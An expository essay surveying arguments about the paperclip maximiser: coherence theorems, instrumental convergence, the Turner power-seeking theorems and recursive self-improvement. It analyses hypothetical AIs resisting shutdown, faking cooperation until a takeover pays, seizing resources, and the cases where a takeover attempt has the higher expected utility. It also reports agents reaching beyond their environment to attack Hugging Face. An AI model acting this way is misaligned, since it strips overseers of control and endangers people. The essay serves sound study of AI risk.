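Some theorists think that capable agents are instead pushed towards a single consistent measure of value. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argues that a self-improving system will tend to express its goals as a utility function and act to maximise it, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. His argument is about what very capable agents would become, so inconsistency measured in today's models doesn't refute it.

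An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity acts as if it were maximising expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. The usual argument for these axioms is that someone could exploit an agent that broke one of them, for instance an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

Suppose a machine prefers steel to copper, copper to zinc, and zinc to steel, and will pay £1 to swap a ton of one metal for a ton of another it prefers. It starts with a ton of zinc and £100. A trader offers it copper for its zinc and £1, and it accepts. It then accepts steel for the copper and £1, and zinc for the steel and £1. The machine now has its zinc back and £97. If the trades continue, after 100 of them it has a ton of copper and no money. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

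It seems the machine could escape the cycle by thinking ahead. Suppose the trader will leave as soon as the machine refuses an offer. The machine knows that if it gets the steel, it will pay to exchange it for zinc. Trading copper for steel would therefore leave it with zinc, which it likes less than copper. So it pays £1 for the copper, refuses the steel, and ends up with something it likes better than what it had.

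Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) showed that a more persistent trader can defeat this plan. This trader comes back for three rounds whatever happens, and each time offers the metal that the machine prefers to the one it is holding. In the last round the machine accepts, because there are no later trades to consider. In the second round it is holding copper, and it can foresee that it will end up with zinc if it accepts and steel if it waits. It prefers zinc, so it accepts. In the first round it can foresee that accepting will lead to three trades and bring it back to zinc, while declining will lead to two and leave it with steel, so it accepts then too. It ends up paying £3 for the zinc it already had, despite reasoning correctly at every step.

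Circular preferences therefore handicap an agent that wants money or anything money can buy. But this falls far short of showing that every capable agent will act as a maximiser of one utility function.

### What the argument leaves out

Taken literally, the claim that an agent acts as if it were maximising some utility function excludes nothing. Shah makes this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any behaviour at all, such as a robot that just twitches. Now define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

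U(h) = 1 if the robot does in history h exactly what it in fact does, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

The robot maximises this function by twitching. The machine that paid £3 for its own zinc can also be described as maximising a function, since it may value a history in which it makes three trades.

The claim tells us something about behaviour only if we limit what the utility function can be about, for instance to how much metal and money the agent ends up with. That limit is an assumption about what the agent wants, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. It may be reasonable, since companies want AI systems that get results, but then the case for expecting maximisers depends on what companies will build, not on mathematics.

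Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, is also weaker than the rule against circles. Suppose an AI can save either an old archive or a forest. It doesn't prefer one to the other, but it isn't indifferent either, because it would still have no preference if £1 were added to the archive. It starts with the archive and £1. Since it has no preference between that and the forest, it might swap them for the forest. It might then swap the forest for the archive alone, since it has no preference between those either. It would end up with the archive but without the £1, which is worse than where it began.

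The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple remedy in *There are no coherence theorems*. The agent should never choose anything that it likes less than something it has already turned down. Once it has given up the archive plus £1, it will refuse the archive alone and keep the forest. It avoids the loss and still has no preference between archives and forests.

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) reply in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with such gaps can still gain by closing them. Such an agent is like a committee of two, one member for archives and one for forests, each with a veto. Suppose one proposal would give the archives 10 points and take 1 point from the forests, and another would do the reverse. Both members score 0 if each vetoes the proposal that hurts its own side, but each gains 9 if they agree to accept both proposals. Over many decisions, the committee does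 best by settling on a rate of exchange between archives and forests, which amounts to a single utility function with two terms.

This pressure might not close the gaps, because the members might fail to agree or the agent's makers might have reasons to keep the gaps. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Bales rejects the wider argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility. In practice, an agent also needs protection only from the money pumps it is likely to meet. A machine that had already overpowered everyone else would have no traders left to exploit it, though it could still waste effort by cycling through the same choices on its own.

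### One utility function, many values

Even if the argument succeeds and every superintelligence maximises a single utility function, that function could still be complex. A utility function puts all outcomes on one scale, but any number of things can affect an outcome's place on that scale. An agent that cared about justice, music, forests and a million other things could have consistent preferences.

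Nor does having one function make an agent single-minded. Suppose a machine has 100 square kilometres of land to divide between paperclip factories and forest. Let p be the area it gives to factories and f the area it leaves as forest. If its utility function is

U = 2p + f

it does best to build factories everywhere, which scores 200. If its utility function is

U = √p + √f

each extra square kilometre of either kind adds less than the one before. Giving all the land to one use scores 10, and an even split scores about 14.1. The second machine maximises one function just as strictly as the first, and it keeps half the forest.

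The second machine is less reassuring than it may seem. It could score 20 with 200 square kilometres, so it has a reason to take its neighbours' land. Its utility function, like the paperclip maximiser's, doesn't include the people who live there.

Pinker's example of AI doomsday in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) is closer to this second machine. It comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment. This AI has several drives, including succeeding at its tasks and advancing AI research, but no drive to make paperclips.

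## Instrumental convergence and how far it goes

An AI could cover the prairies with factories and solar panels because they are useful to it, without valuing them for their own sake. P4, the premise that a simple goal gives a system reason to gain resources and protect itself, applies the instrumental convergence thesis to the paperclip maximiser. Critics generally accept that resources are useful, but deny that their usefulness alone makes an agent dangerous.

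### Five means to more paperclips

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives. They include improving oneself, clarifying one's goals, preserving those goals, staying in existence and acquiring resources. Bostrom's later list has five items, and each follows from the paperclip goal in one step:

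- Self-preservation: a machine that no longer exists can't make paperclips.
- Goal preservation: a machine that comes to want staples will stop making paperclips.
- Cognitive enhancement: a better planner finds ways to make more paperclips.
- Better technology: better equipment gets more paperclips out of the same steel.
- Resources: more steel and energy make more paperclips.

Omohundro's drive to clarify goals isn't on Bostrom's list. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) illustrates it with a chess program that has to work out how much each game matters when people also want it to play draughts. A paperclip maximiser has nothing to weigh against paperclips, so it has little need for this drive.

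Self-improvement enters the threat model through cognitive enhancement, as a means to the machine's goal. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips an hour and could stop for 200 hours to redesign itself to make 150 an hour. If it has 1,000 hours left, the redesign gives it 800 × 150 = 120,000 paperclips instead of 100,000. If it has only 500 hours left, it gets 300 × 150 = 45,000 instead of 50,000. The redesign increases the total only if the machine has more than 600 hours left, so a machine has much more reason to improve itself when its goal has no end date than when its task is urgent. Whether it is able to improve itself depends on P1.

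### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from what would help agents to what they are likely to do. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one:

- Goal realization: certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

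The five one-step derivations support only goal realization. Extending them to goal pursuit requires considering the downsides. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help Gallow achieve many goals but isn't worth the time or the risk of failure. Some people reply that acquiring power would have far smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions.

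The claim that an AI would pursue its goals to a catastrophic degree needs a further argument. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a far more modest pursuit of money than robbing a bank. Very few people seek total control over humanity, partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that competing goals can also limit self-preservation. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve one goal but hinder another, such as respecting what people want. We can't predict what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them.

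A paperclip maximiser has only one goal, so no other goal would restrain it. Suppose it can make 10^12 paperclips by working peacefully for its owners. It could instead try to take over the world, which would yield 10^20 paperclips if it succeeded and none if it failed. The attempt has the higher expected utility if its chance of success exceeds 10^12 / 10^20, or one in 100 million. The machine may still wait, because its chances could improve. Bostrom warns that such an agent could cooperate while cooperation served its goal, and that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to do better by destroying humanity.

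Suppose the machine has a second goal, which is for humans to keep control of their own future. If it values this as much as 10^21 paperclips, it will never attempt the takeover, because even success would leave it worse off. If it values human control at only 10^15 paperclips, the second goal barely changes the calculation. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", in which an agent can achieve so much of one goal that it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives that harm far too little weight. A pure paperclip maximiser gives the harm no weight at all, but an agent with several goals may or may not fail in these ways, so the claim that it will needs an argument.

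The argument therefore relies on the assumption of a simple goal mainly at this step. The assumption lets it move from the claim that the agent pursues its goal to the claim that this pursuit is catastrophic, without further claims about the agent's psychology. But P5 then applies only to agents with such a goal, so defending P6 requires showing that people could end up building one.

### Ten paperclips

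However, a single goal is not enough to give a machine a reason to take over. The machine in the takeover example has a reason because there is no limit to how many paperclips its goal calls for. If its goal were to make only ten, it would have little use for a planet's resources.

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would be irrational, because that would delay the milk. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds the goal of buying a stick of gum, for which a dollar is as good as a million. Some goals, such as being middle class, even rule out great wealth.

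The usual reply is that uncertainty would still lead an AI with a limited goal to seek more resources. Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* about a machine whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to check again, and more resources would let it check better.

The reply is correct, but the drive it restores may be very weak. Suppose a machine assigns utility 1 to any outcome in which it has at least ten paperclips at the end and 0 to any other. It makes ten, counts them, and is 99.9999% sure that it has ten and will keep them. Nothing it does after that can raise its expected utility by more than 0.000001. It will count again if doing so has no downside. But if trying to seize a laboratory full of better cameras carried even a one-in-1,000 chance that people would melt down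 the paperclips and switch the machine off for good, the attempt would lower its expected utility by far more than better cameras could raise it. The machine that wanted unlimited paperclips would accept almost any risk of failure for a chance to take over the planet.

The safety of the ten-paperclip machine still depends on its circumstances. If it could take over with almost no risk and no effort, it would have a slight reason to do so and no reason not to. Its designers could remove that reason by penalising it for using resources, or by letting it stop once it was 99% sure it had made ten paperclips, in which case it would no longer be a maximiser.

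A limited goal can also be hard to reach. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had a finite task, but they looked for help outside the environment their developers had given them. Whether an agent seeks extra resources depends on how much they would improve its chances of success, and they can improve them a lot even when the task is finite.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

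Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, so examples like milk and gum don't refute it. Gallow tests the general claim by asking what a perfectly rational agent would probably do if its desires were chosen at random.

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and the agent's desires give each world a number, its utility. These utilities are random, subject to three conditions. They all have the same expected value, each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as the same amount below it, and each is independent of the others. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility.

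For any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But when it has three or more options, or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases that make some acts more likely than others.

The agent favours acts that leave less to chance. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is the utility of that world, which may be very high or very low. If an act could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of their four utilities, which tends to fall near the middle. When utilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this average varies only half as much as a single utility does. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best option or the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

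The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between A and B, and could first adopt new desires that would make it choose A. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever option it now prefers, while changing them will get it A. Even if it also cares about the change itself, it is comparing the higher of two random values with a single random value. If all three values come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

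For a similar reason, the agent favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose it is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It will take the first prize only if it likes that prize best, so it has a four-in-five chance of waiting.

Gallow derives only one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, goal preservation, from these biases. The other four (self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources) don't follow. Cognitive enhancement might even leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. A bias towards having further choices also isn't a desire to survive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets it choose again if it survives. More of its possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so it will probably play despite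 the risk of dying.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that none of its models contain actions like the ones in dispute. The commenter proposed a world of 1,000 numbers that an agent can edit over a million steps. Some actions make small edits, while others improve the agent's technology so that later edits are larger. Gallow replied that the result holds for every decision problem, since any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. The commenter answered that two particular plans could be equally likely to be preferred even if nearly all the best plans began by improving technology.

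Gallow admitted not knowing what the agent would do in the proposed world. More plans may begin with a step that opens up further choices, but those plans may also leave more to chance.

Much depends on Gallow's condition that the values an agent assigns to different worlds are independent, which other commenters thought unrealistic. Suppose an agent can set a dial to 49, 50 or 51, or first build a tool that lets it choose 30, 50 or 70. If the value of each setting is independent of the rest, the tool doesn't help, because the agent chooses among three random values either way. But if neighbouring settings have similar values, the agent will usually want the tool, because 49, 50 and 51 are about equally good, while 30 or 70 might be much better.

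Most goals that people can describe are like this. For a paperclip maximiser, a world with one more paperclip is only slightly better, and a world with a trillion more is far better. Gallow's results are therefore weak evidence about the paperclip maximiser. But they show that the general thesis needs some assumption about what agents want, although its appeal was supposed to be that it needed almost none. Thorstad draws the same conclusion from them.

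### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin finds a gap earlier in the argument, in the claim that acquiring vast resources would "promote" almost any goal. On the most natural account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but philosophers have struggled to say what the act should be compared with. Comparing it with doing nothing fails when doing nothing is the best way to succeed. Sharadin's example is Artie, a job applicant who will get the job unless he does anything further about it. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but by this comparison it doesn't, because it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

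Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative, which can make an alarming argument harmless. For example, whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison, but this gives us no reason to fear him unless he is likely to face that choice.

For almost any goal, extreme resources are better than none. But an AI could nearly always acquire a moderate amount, so the worrying claim is that extreme resources are also better than moderate ones. The stick of gum example shows that this is false for many goals.

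Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On this account, a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand promotes that goal with every grain it counts. Acquiring a power station doesn't promote the goal, because a power station isn't part of the world the goal describes. This seems to leave out the usefulness that makes people want power stations. Sharadin accepts that a power station could make a full count more likely, but this again raises the question of what baseline to compare that likelihood with.

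Goals with no upper limit are a harder case for Sharadin's argument. Sharadin replies that defenders of the thesis haven't shown that most goals are of this kind, and that even when having extreme resources would be better than having moderate ones, trying to get them is harder and can fail in worse ways. Sharadin would happily own many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them.

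These criticisms largely don't apply to the paperclip maximiser. It maximises expected utility, so it already compares each act with every available alternative and doesn't need a separate theory of promotion. It also accounts for the difficulty of the attempt. A weak machine might well do better with moderate resources, but the machine in the takeover example would do better to attempt a takeover than to work peacefully forever if its chance of success were above one in 100 million. Sharadin's argument weakens the claim about almost any goal much more than it weakens P4.

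### Tarsney's partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, defends part of the general thesis of instrumental convergence. Its results assume less about goals and situations than the formal power-seeking theorems in machine learning do, but they still assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and the probabilities it could give them. If a new position lets an agent do everything it could do before and something else as well, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the new position over the old one. If the new position widens the agent's range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others is almost certain to choose it. Whatever the agent could achieve before, it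 can now do slightly better by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

This recovers several of the items that Gallow could not. A surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival widens the range of results it can get. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so the information doesn't narrow that range. The argument is weaker for resources, because few resources help with every goal.

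In real choices, almost every option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will favour. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose one of two powers. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost raises one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8.3%.

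| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost, so neither is the greater power for both agents. The machine that has finished its ten paperclips is easy to please because any future in which they survive satisfies it. The paperclip maximiser is very hard to please because nearly every future contains far fewer paperclips than the best future does.

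These differences matter less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would include both the veto and the boost. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected utility to have reason to seek it, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for such power, the thesis may predict little. The defence therefore works best for a machine that is already far more capable than everyone else, and so depends on P1.

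Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it from people. If friends ordering a pizza will each go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings without taking power from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. People want the Earth's iron for purposes other than paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser would compete with them.

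### How strong the drive must be

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne used instrumental convergence to argue that powerful AI systems might destroy humanity. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc questions how far instrumental convergence goes. A father needs some resources and power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. Svarc adds that more capable agents may have more varied goals, which could include deferring to humans or avoiding violence. To support the conclusion that AI might destroy humanity, the argument needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power at humanity's expense is an AI's best option overall.

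Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne largely accept this point about degree, but reply that the strength of the drive depends on an AI's circumstances as well as its goals. If people keep destroying AI systems to replace them with better ones, taking what they produce and frustrating most of what they want, an ordinary wish to survive could lead to catastrophe. They split the probability of such a catastrophe into three factors: how likely the AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. Values of 50%, 40% and 10%, for example, would give 2%. A few percentage points are enough for their argument, because they treat instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed.

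They also question Svarc's comparison with nation-states, which often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. States keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the others could do, but humans may be unable to threaten a superintelligence in the same way.

Their reply suits an AI with several goals better than it suits a paperclip maximiser. Kinder treatment might satisfy an AI that wants to survive and do some work of its own, but a paperclip maximiser would accept it only while it expected peace to yield more paperclips than conquest.

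## Mathematical theorems about power-seeking

Gallow and Tarsney reason about rational agents in general. An older group of theorems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known result, a proof that in many environments, most ways of scoring outcomes make it best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown.

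### States, rewards and power

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent that acts one step at a time. A state is a complete description of the situation, such as the position of every piece in a board game. In each state the agent picks an action, and the next state depends only on the current state, that action, and sometimes chance. A reward function R assigns each state a number. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state.

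An agent may care less about later rewards than about earlier ones. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much later rewards count. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on scores

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the agent's score. With γ very close to 1, the score depends almost entirely on where the agent ends up. An optimal policy earns the highest possible score, and V*(s) is the score it earns from state s.

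A hypothetical warehouse robot can either press its own off switch, which shuts it down permanently, or walk into a corridor. From the corridor it can enter any one of three rooms, and it stays for good in the one it picks.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best possible score over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

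Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a running total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down gets the reward of that state, which is 1/2 on average. A robot in the corridor can choose the best of three rewards, which is 3/4 on average. These averages are the power of the two states.

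The action that leads to more power isn't always the better one, because gaining power can take an agent out of its way. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is best for two thirds of reward functions.

### Eighteen rankings out of 24

If the robot maximizes only its long-run average reward, the corridor doesn't matter, and it only has to compare four final states: shutdown and the three rooms. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank them. Shutdown comes first in 6 rankings and a room comes first in the other 18, so staying on is optimal under three quarters of them.

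Swapping outcomes gives the same answer without listing every ranking. If a ranking puts shutdown first, swapping shutdown with room A puts room A first, so the robot should walk into the corridor. Swapping shutdown with room B or room C instead gives two more rankings that favour the corridor. Each ranking that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to three that favour the corridor.

The general theorem relies on the same kind of swap. Let L(s) be the set of long-run futures open to an agent in state s, each recorded as the share of its time that the agent ends up spending in each state. Let φ be a relabelling that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. The symmetry condition is that relabelling turns every future open from s′ into one that is open from s:

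φ · L(s′) ⊆ L(s)

In the example, s′ is shutdown and s is the corridor. Shutdown offers one future, which is to stay there for ever. Swapping shutdown with room A turns this into staying in room A for ever, which the robot can do from the corridor. When the condition holds,

POWER(s, 1) ≥most POWER(s′, 1)

The sign "≥most" compares two states across every version of a reward function, or of a probability distribution over reward functions, that results from rearranging the same rewards among the states. It means that, for any starting function or distribution, state s has more power than s′ in at least as many versions as it has less. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for every discount rate, but it requires a stricter symmetry that covers the whole future and not just the long run.

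A companion theorem shows that an agent that maximises its average reward tends to end up somewhere other than any one given final state, for most reward functions in the same sense of "most". Since nothing leads out of shutdown, such an agent has to avoid entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including many that are very different from the game's usual score.

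### One vote for each reordering

The step from "most rankings" to "most agents" requires the further assumption that every reordering of the rewards is equally likely. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote, and acknowledge in a footnote that some reorderings may be more likely than others in practice.

The outcome can depend on this assumption. Suppose the robot's designers, wanting it to accept shutdown, make each of the 6 rankings with shutdown first ten times as likely as each of the other 18. The odds that the robot ranks shutdown first are then 60 to 18, so it presses its off switch about 77% of the time. The theorem is still true of this robot, but it no longer predicts what the robot will do.

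Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This claim about engineering may well be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Agents that are not perfect optimisers

Trained systems rarely find an optimal policy, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. An agent is retargetable if, for every setting of its parameters that makes it choose an outcome from set A, n rearrangements of that setting make it choose from set B, with no rearrangement counted twice. At least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A. In the warehouse example, n is 3, which gives the split of 18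 settings to 6.

The settings don't have to be goals. One imaginary Pac-Man player reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. This player has no goal, but it survives on five of its six settings. A player that walks into the ghost on every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods produce more retargetable systems. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to find treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, an early algorithm, explores too badly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure can't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can find its way around the level and would go wherever the rewards were highest. On this account, the agents of 2022 couldn't learn behaviour as complicated as resisting shutdown, but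 more capable ones might.

If this is right, the same property makes systems both useful and risky, since people want systems that they can direct to many different tasks. But the theorem counts every setting equally, while developers choose settings deliberately. Self-protection is also not always a fault. Turner and Tadepalli point out that people would want a robot mapmaker to keep itself from being deactivated.

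### Taking resources from other regions

None of these models contains resources such as steel or energy. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), that includes them. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses how to act in each region and how many resources to spend there. It tries to maximise the sum of its utilities over all regions and steps.

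Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems concern "cheap lunches", ways of acting in a region that always return the resources spent there and sometimes yield more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, taking a cheap lunch there never makes its plan worse. If the extra resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could by taking none from the region, every optimal plan takes some. If the agent does care about the region, but by at most c, every optimal plan still takes some when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

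They illustrate this with a universe of bits divided into regions. A bit is 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). Turning a 1 into an X releases one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants 1s, and gives each region a weight for how much it values 1s there.

Suppose people live in one region and the agent's factories stand in another, each with five 1s and five 0s. The factory region has weight 1. If the people's region has weight 0, the agent burns the five 1s there and uses the energy to turn the factory region's five 0s into 1s. A weight of 0.5 gives the same result, because the agent loses 0.5 for each 1 it burns and gains 1 for each 1 it creates. If the weight is 2, the agent burns the factory region's 1s and fills the people's region with 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that the agent never leaves the people's region alone. Even when it cares a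 great deal about the region, it rearranges it to suit its own idea of what is good there.

This model fits the paperclip maximiser better than the warehouse does, because the maximiser gives human welfare a weight of zero. Thorstad finds the result true but unsurprising, and remarks that someone who cares little for the welfare of coffee beans will grind them every morning. He also points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give human welfare a high weight. Whether they could do so reliably is a question about P6, the premise that existing methods can produce such a system.

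The model also makes conquest easy. Each region changes based only on its current state and the agent's action there, so people cannot strike back at the factories. The model shows what an indifferent agent would do with access to everyone's resources, but explains little about how the agent would get that access.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's main objection to the work of Turner and colleagues is that an agent may keep its options open and avoid shutdown without wanting to take power from anyone, so their proofs don't show that it would. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that removing humanity could even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer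 agents to interact with.

The theorems also define "power" so broadly that an agent gains it whenever it puts itself in a better position to reach its goals, whether those are to save the whales or drink green tea. If the only reward function considered values shutdown and nothing else, shutdown has the most power of any state, though people wouldn't normally say that a machine that switched itself off for this reason was seizing power.

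Thorstad gives another example of why counting rankings is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. There are again 24 ways to rank the options, and 18 of them put a crime first. But it would be absurd to conclude that Thorstad will probably commit one, because his upbringing didn't pick his ranking at random. He argues that a superintelligent system with even a modest capacity for moral learning wouldn't acquire its values at random either. The point about randomness is sound even if one doesn't share his optimism about moral learning. Training could still go wrong in some systematic way, but anyone who predicts that would have to show how.

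Thorstad also proposes a trick he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states, where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the warehouse robot's off switch led to a Dreamland of nine states, there would be 12 final states, and the best one would be in Dreamland in three quarters of all rankings. If counting final states predicts behaviour, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But the count is a poor guide to what a clever agent will choose if the agent would notice that all nine states amount to much the same thing, and then the argument about shutdown, which relies on the same kind of count, is unconvincing too.

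A paperclip maximiser would refuse Dreamland because there are no paperclips in it, and would refuse shutdown for the same reason. Its goal already fixes its ranking, so counting other possible rankings adds nothing to the case that it would protect itself. The theorems support the general idea behind P4, the premise that a goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gain resources. Turner and colleagues cover self-protection, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares cover resources. Turner and colleagues give almost no support to P5, the premise that the system would go as far as disempowering humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to supporting it, but only for an agent that cares too little about people and can already reach what they own.

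### Turner's later view

Turner has since criticized his own theorems. A footnote in a revised version of the first paper, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces, says that the paper assumes a reward function describes a trained agent's goals. That assumption is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but in other cases it is sometimes false. In training, a reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and the system does not necessarily end up with the reward as its goal.

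Turner now thinks it was a mistake to study optimal policies for a reward function, and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the proofs. He includes both papers among the counting arguments that give little evidence about what training will produce. But he still finds the theorems informative about an agent that chooses between plans by scoring their results, for instance by the number of diamonds or paperclips. The theorems may therefore describe a paperclip maximiser reasonably well but give little reason to expect one.

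Turner remains worried about AI. He said on Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates, that until late 2021 he put the chance of doom at about 80 to 85% if people developed AI of human-level generality, and that technical work on alignment has since gone very well. In October 2026 he still gave a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. In NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence when explaining why safety researchers were leaving the big AI companies.

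## Recursive self-improvement and its limits

A paperclip maximiser no more capable than a person is unlikely to take over the world, even if its goal gives it strong reason to try. The threat model therefore needs P1, the premise that an AI system can become superintelligent. In the older version of the model, the system does this through recursive self-improvement. Critics doubt that the gains would continue, or that they would come quickly, though few deny that one AI could help build a better one.

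### Good's argument

Good's case for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine could therefore design an even better machine.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The argument is fairly safe up to step 3. If people managed to design the first machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. But step 4 requires more than an endless series of improvements, because the improvements could shrink. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine would then design a better one, but none would be more than about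 21% better than the first.

Chalmers fills this gap with a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, the gains don't shrink. As evidence, Chalmers argues that Alan Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average human's, yet Turing designed a computer and an average human would have designed "nothing of importance".

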